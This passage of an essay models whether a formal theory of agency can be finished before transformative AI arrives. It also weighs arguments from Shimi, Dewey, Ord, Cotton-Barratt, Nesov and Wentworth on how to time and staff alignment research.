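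A speed-up that starts now is a generous assumption, though. The systems able to find definitions may be nearly the same as the ones that make AI transformative, and in that case they would appear only shortly before the deadline. Suppose that the deadline is exactly three years away and that the speed-up applies only in the last year. The chance of success is then

1 − e^(−(2 × 0.023 + 1 × 0.23)) ≈ 24%

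If the date of transformative AI is uncertain but has the same three-year median, the answer is again about 24%. The next table gives the results of this calculation for all three completion rates.

| Speed-up | r = 2.3% | r = 1% | r = 0.4% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9% | 4% | 2% |
| Tenfold, from now on | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Tenfold, in the last year only | 24% | 11% | 5% |

AI might also speed up only some of the work. At 2.3% a year, the average wait is about 43 years. If proving and testing take up half of that and AI does them ten times as fast, the average wait falls to about 24 years, or a rate of 4.2% a year. The chance of finishing before transformative AI, if its median arrival is three years away, is then about 15%. Even if AI did the proving and testing instantly, the chance would rise only to 17%, because the other half would take as long as before.

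People also need time to understand a definition and build something with it. If that takes six months, a tenfold speed-up in the last of exactly three years gives a 15% chance of finding a definition in time to use it, instead of 24%. If it takes a full year, any definition found during the speed-up comes too late, and the chance is 4.5%, the same as without help from AI.

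## How to divide research effort

If the median wait for transformative AI is three years, the completion rates from the histories imply a 2% to 9% chance that agency will get an accepted definition first. To decide how many people should look for one, a funder also needs to know how much a finished theory would help, how much each extra researcher adds, and what those researchers would otherwise do.

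### What the theory would be for

In 2021 the alignment researcher Adam Shimi argued against organising the whole field around agency. He divided alignment into defining the AI systems people will build and the behaviour people want from them, working out what those definitions imply, and solving the resulting problem. Shimi accepted that a complete understanding of agency might make the rest easy. But he expected it to take decades at best and centuries at worst, because the first paradigm of a science usually can't answer the questions that later scientists find fundamental. He wanted research on agency to continue while other people looked for solutions using whatever definitions they had.

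The histories support his conclusion more strongly than his range, since logicians defined computation eight years after they asked for a procedure. But at a completion rate of 1% a year, there is a 90% chance of having no definition after ten years, which is reason enough not to put all research effort into finding one. Shimi also warned against fixing the definitions too early. If logicians had settled on the primitive recursive functions before 1928, they would have left out Ackermann's function.

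How bad it would be to miss the deadline depends on what the theory is for. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, separate four arguments that supporters of agent foundations often run together:

- **Incidental utility:** the research produces useful by-products, such as a clearer idea of how a flawed decision procedure could make an AI system fail.
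- **Deconfusion:** people who are less confused about agents will avoid more mistakes and notice more of those they make.
- **Precise specification:** the theory will be exact enough to build at least one safe system from the ground up.
- **Prediction:** the theory will be exact enough to say roughly what any agent will do, including a neural network that nobody understands.

Prediction requires much more than precise specification does, because it has to work for every system instead of one. Both need something like an accepted formalism, so the low chance of finishing one in time counts heavily against them. The arguments from incidental utility and deconfusion can succeed without such a formalism.

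A rough concept of agency could be useful for aligning AI even if no one has made it precise. Some supporters of deconfusion say that aligning AI without understanding agency would be like flying to the Moon without having invented calculus. Taken literally, this comparison doesn't show that we need a precise definition, because a rocket engineer needs derivatives, which Newton could calculate in 1666, but doesn't need the rigorous definition of 1872.

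But mathematicians made the errors in calculus when they moved beyond familiar functions. People could make similar errors when they apply a rough concept of agency to a system more capable than any before it, and they may discover an exception through an accident instead of a paper like Abel's. So partial theories are most promising where people can test them on existing systems.

Daniel Dewey, who led the technical AI safety programme at the funder Open Philanthropy, published the most detailed doubts in 2017. He agreed with MIRI that AIXI and similar theories were unsatisfactory accounts of reasoning. But he had found no case of anyone using a complete axiomatic description to predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. He suspected that the concepts in such theories would fit early advanced AI badly, especially if it resembled the neural networks of the time.

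Dewey's colleagues had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review five of MIRI's papers. The reviews suggested that the work had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical research. Dewey considered whether MIRI's unusual style had put the reviewers off, but they mostly seemed to have understood the papers, and some found the work novel and impressive.

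Dewey gave a 20% chance that a mature theory would significantly help if people did little other alignment research. He lowered this to 10% because other approaches might be enough, above all training AI to reason as people do from human examples and feedback. If the chance of finishing before AI is 4%, which corresponds to a 1% completion rate and a three-year median, the chance of a theory that both arrives in time and matters is about 0.4%, assuming the two chances are independent. His 10% estimate is nine years old, but nothing since then gives much reason to raise it, because companies still build their systems by training neural networks.

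David Manheim defended mathematical work on agents in 2023, arguing that AI might take longer than people expect, particularly if governments intervene, and that methods good enough for human-level AI might fail for superintelligence. He also thought machine-learning safety was no longer short of money and that many people suited to the mathematics were less suited to experiments. A mathematician who commented on his essay compared the situation to physics, where intuition failed at small scales and physicists had to rely on abstract theory.

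Manheim also claimed that foundational work had guided later experiments, and readers pressed him for examples. One example he gave was Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. He linked it to experiments on AI systems that learn the wrong goal. A reader objected that the early work on this was conceptual and hardly mathematical, and Manheim replied that people had meant exactly this kind of work by "mathematical AI safety" a few years earlier. Either way, his examples support the case for deconfusion but don't show that anyone needed an exact definition.

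### When to do which work

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 paper by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives a general account of which work to do early. His main reason for waiting is what he called nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade on a distant danger may find that she studied the wrong danger or the wrong part of it, that other people would have done the work anyway, or that later tools make it easy. Ord thought that specific research done far in advance could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

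Some kinds of work are more valuable when done early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it early prevents more wasted effort. Researchers trained early use their skills for more of their careers. Recruiting brings in people who recruit others, and Ord thought an hour of early recruiting could yield a hundred hours of work later.

Ord's remaining reason for starting early, serial depth, bears most directly on agency. Some research consists of stages that have to be done in order. If a theory needs four stages of two years each, work has to start eight years before the deadline, and hiring ten times as many people in the last three years won't make up for a late start. Ord was least certain of this effect, partly because the business examples he knew suggested lead times of only a couple of years.

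Agency seems to need an early start by this test, since Wentworth describes his work as a search for one foothold after another. But people also understand the problem poorly, which favours waiting. MIRI's second programme and Wentworth's image editor were both specific research that failed. On Ord's account, theorists in 2014 had reason to start at once and to expect that much of their work would be wasted.

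Ord recommended a decade of mostly recruiting and course-setting because, in the surveys he relied on, the median expert expected human-level AI around 2040 to 2050. His reasoning leads to different advice if the wait is one to three years. A student who starts a doctorate in agent foundations now may then not finish in time, and no later period will make the problem easier to see.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives another reason to prepare for early AI even when it is unlikely. If AI comes soon, less work will have been done in total, so each researcher-year counts for more. If we don't know whether a problem needs 10, 100 or 1,000 researcher-years, going from 10 to 100 has about the same chance of solving it as going from 100 to 1,000. The chance of success then grows with the logarithm of the work done, as Cotton-Barratt also argued in a series of posts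 on research priorities, and the value of an extra researcher-year is roughly proportional to 1/x when the total is x.

To compare AI within 20 years with AI in the following 50, he multiplied three ratios, using the median guesses of colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute:

- Early AI was 0.22 times as likely as later AI.
- Work on early AI was 1.5 times as well aimed, because people could see that problem better.
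- Later AI would receive ten times as much work in total.

The product, 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, is 3.3, so an extra researcher would do about three times as much good preparing for early AI as for later AI. But guesses of the third ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30, which would put the product anywhere from about 0.5 to 10. A second model, in which work today attracts more work later, gave 0.22 × 3, or about 0.7, which slightly favours later AI. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models.

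The first ratio would be much higher today. If early and later AI were equally likely and the other guesses stayed the same, the first model would give a ratio of 15 to 1 in favour of early AI. This doesn't mean that all theorists should hurry to define agency. Cotton-Barratt noted that preparing for early AI may mean making assumptions about what kind of AI will arrive and solving only those cases. For agency, that would mean developing a theory of trained neural networks and leaving bacteria and markets for later.

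Nick Bostrom proposed another test in the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a discovery is worth only as much as having the answer earlier than we otherwise would. If the answer can wait, thinkers could leave it to more capable successors and work on making sure those successors will exist. His advice concerned some of the best minds at the margin, and he didn't want everyone to give up pure mathematics or philosophy. According to *Superintelligence 29*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, his examples of questions where an early answer matters a lot include those about AI safety.

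*Superintelligence odds and ends V* (Haggstrom, 2014) defends this view but points out an odd consequence. Two teams announced proofs of Parisi's conjecture, a problem about random assignments, on the same day. If the proof would otherwise have taken another ten years, the two teams together saved ten years, yet on this view each team's work is worthless because the other team had the proof anyway. The work of Church, Turing and Post would be worth almost as little. But Gödel accepted only Turing's argument, so three versions of one result may not be equally useful.

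A commenter on Haggstrom's essay raised a more practical difficulty. Google's original search method relied on the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which was then about a century old. A 50-year delay in proving it would not have hurt Google, but a 200-year delay would have, and nobody could have known this in advance.

Agency is easier to judge than those examples because the problem has a deadline. Knowing how to tell whether a trained network pursues goals would be far more useful before superintelligence than after it, when a superintelligent system could presumably work out the answer. Whether a bacterium is an agent could be settled later, except that Wentworth uses bacteria to test theories he wants to apply to neural networks.

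### What short timelines do to the value of the work

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Nesov, April 2025) argues that theorists should keep working even on problems they have no hope of finishing. AI systems may soon be able to continue the research, and people can direct them better if the subject is already partly worked out. Without such work, the choice of what to study would depend more on the AI's own judgement. Charbel-Raphaël replied that a half-finished paper is better than nothing, but that short timelines probably reduce the value of such research by a factor of 10. Time spent on it also leaves less for experiments on existing systems or for policy.

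We can check this factor against the race between the two waits. The chance that the definition comes first is P = r/(r + a), where r is the completion rate and a is the yearly chance of transformative AI. If extra effort raises r by a small proportion x, P rises by about

x × ra/(r + a)² = x × P(1 − P)

Suppose that 1% more effort raises the completion rate by 1%. With r at 2.3% and a median wait of three years, P is 0.091, so 1% more effort raises P by 1% of 0.091 × 0.909, or 0.08 percentage points. The next table gives this gain, in percentage points, for other cases.

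| Median wait for transformative AI | r = 2.3% | r = 1% | r = 0.4% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 0.031 | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| 3 years | 0.082 | 0.040 | 0.017 |
| 6 years | 0.14 | 0.073 | 0.032 |
| 24 years | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

Shortening the median from 24 years to three divides the gain by three at the short-interval rate of 2.3%, by about five at 1%, and by about six at the long-interval rate of 0.4%. Charbel-Raphaël's factor of 10 is larger than any of these, but he was thinking of waits of months or a few years. If the median is one year, the factor ranges from 8 to 19.

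The result assumes people can use a theory as soon as it appears. If they need five years to apply it, the cut for a three-year median grows to a factor of 8 to 18, so a factor of 10 looks about right. With a one-year median and the same delay, almost no value remains except what Nesov described.

Another assumption behind the table, that the extra effort continues until either the definition or AI arrives, has the opposite effect. At the 2.3% rate, that takes 19 years on average if the median time to AI is 24 years, but only four if the median is three. The longer median therefore gives three times the gain for about five times the work. If the theory could be applied immediately, a researcher-year would be worth more when AI is close, because someone else would be less likely to find the definition in time anyway. If applying the theory takes five years, however, a researcher-year is worth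 roughly half as much with the shorter median. Short timelines therefore greatly reduce what the field can achieve, but reduce the value of one person's next year much less.

The table also leaves out diminishing returns and the possible help from AI, which is what Nesov's argument depends on. Suppose again that transformative AI is exactly three years away, and that AI makes the search for a definition ten times as fast in the last year. People working alone in the first two years would then do only a sixth of the expected work. At r = 2.3%, adding 1% to their work would raise the chance of success by 0.035 percentage points, whereas notes that made the last year's search 1% faster would raise it by 0.17. Nobody has measured how much a half-finished theory speeds up an AI system's research, so the comparison shows only that theorists might do more good by preparing material for AI systems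 than by trying to find a definition before AI can speed up the search.

The history of calculus partly supports Nesov. Lagrange's definition of the derivative failed, but most of his proofs survived. But Charbel-Raphaël worried that a flawed theory could entrench bad ideas in the AI systems that inherit it. Flawed theories can also entrench bad ideas among people. Four years after Kolmogorov's book, probabilists meeting in Geneva were still arguing mainly about von Mises's infinite sequences.

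Charbel-Raphaël also suspected that theorists like the argument because it justifies what they already do. The suspicion is reasonable, but Manheim, who agreed with Nesov in the comments, made a similar complaint about the other side. He thought that people treat their most likely scenario as certain and so undervalue research that is useful only in others. The earlier calculation with two forecasts supports this, since three quarters of the chance of success came from a scenario with 10% of the weight.

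### When theorists should switch

In *The Plan* (2021), Wentworth said he would work on fundamentals until AGI was about 18 to 24 months away, then build whatever he could from the best understanding available. He expected the building to take less than a year, so this left a margin for delays. If he had learned that AGI was two years off, he would have spent a few more months improving his methods for extracting concepts and then applied them to neural networks.

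He argued that engineers can't improve a design by trial and error until they know what would count as an improvement. Making gliders fly farther won't get anyone to the Moon, and people who want skyscrapers should study materials and structures before they build taller stone towers. But he valued engineering as a way to learn, since failed attempts to build amplifiers led to the first decent understanding of semiconductors.

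The rule makes sense for a theory meant for direct use. If applying the theory takes 18 months, a discovery made 17 months before the deadline comes too late. But following the rule requires knowing when 18 to 24 months remain. Someone who relied on Kokotajlo's forecasts in 2026 would have gone from "not yet" to "too late" within three months, skipping the period in which she was supposed to switch.

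Wentworth's later rule, in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, was to keep working on foundations until very late, so that people could judge the research that AI systems produce. This is a better reason to continue when AI is close, because it doesn't require anyone to finish the theory. But theorists must still understand agency well enough to recognise a good definition, and we have no test for that.

Soares and Yudkowsky propose making people more intelligent first, which would mean stopping alignment research for now. In MIRI's 2024 strategy update, Soares also defends this on political grounds, arguing that governments that had halted AI would find it hard to tell when it was safe to resume. He argues that programmes to enhance human thinking, or to run a copy of a human brain on a computer, carry far lower risks and have clearer signs of success. In the same document, Lisa Thiergart, a member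 of MIRI's staff, disagreed with giving research a lower priority. She thought MIRI could do more good in the medium term with research, including theoretical frameworks that draw on its work on agents and could inform safety standards.

Enhancement can't help if transformative AI is three years away, so the proposal depends on a long halt. Suppose governments impose one, enhancement takes 30 years, and it raises the completion rate from 1% a year to 10%. If everyone stopped working on agency until then, the median time to a definition would be about 37 years. If people continued at the old rate, it would be about 34 years, and without enhancement it would be 69. These figures are invented, but they show that even if Soares and Yudkowsky are right, a halt would leave little reason to stop the present work, which costs little and might succeed early.

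### People and money

The people who work on agency are easier to count than the money they receive. MIRI closed its agent foundations team in 2024. *Natural abstractions* gives an estimate of one to ten full-time researchers but names only four: Wentworth, Lorell, Paul Colognese and Sam Eisenstat. If each researcher costs $200,000 a year, ten would cost $2 million a year. Employing one theorist for a year would cost about as much as the recent test of AI models on Erdős conjectures.

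On the same assumption, Sequent, the new nonprofit, would cost $8 million to $16 million a year at its target of 40 to 80 staff, but only a small part of that may go to work on agency.

Most of the field's money has come from philanthropists, who also have to decide when to spend it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, published in 2022, argued that they should probably be spending more right away. It estimated that funds connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources, had grown by 37% a year from 2015 to 2021, to about $46 billion. By Ord's reasoning, growth that fast would favour saving. Money is more flexible than specialised research, but it can also be lost. One of the two funders the paper named, the FTX Foundation, collapsed in November 2022 together with the cryptocurrency exchange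 that financed it.

Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic model gives a simple rule for dividing a workforce. If the gain from an area grows with the logarithm of the number of people in it, one more person adds w/x, where w is the area's importance and x is the number already there. The best division makes w/x the same in every area, so each area should get people in proportion to its importance. Suppose a funder with 100 researchers would put 20 on agency if transformative AI were decades away. If short timelines made agency a third as important and changed nothing else, agency should get about eight people. It should get four if its importance fell sixfold, and two or three if it fell tenfold.

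So even someone who accepts Charbel-Raphaël's factor should keep a few people on the problem, unless she already thought it deserved almost nobody, as she might if she accepts Dewey's 10%. The starting figure of 20 is arbitrary, and experiments and policy probably become more important as AI gets closer, which would lower all three answers. But so few people work on the subject that ending it would free at most about ten for other work, and if Manheim is right, many of them would be less useful there.

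What those few people work on matters at least as much as how many there are. With one to three years left, they are least likely to produce a complete theory of every kind of agent. A definition that covers only trained neural networks is less ambitious, and people can test it on existing networks. Lists of requirements, failed definitions and counterexamples would help AI systems that take over the search, and writing them down would prepare people to judge the results.
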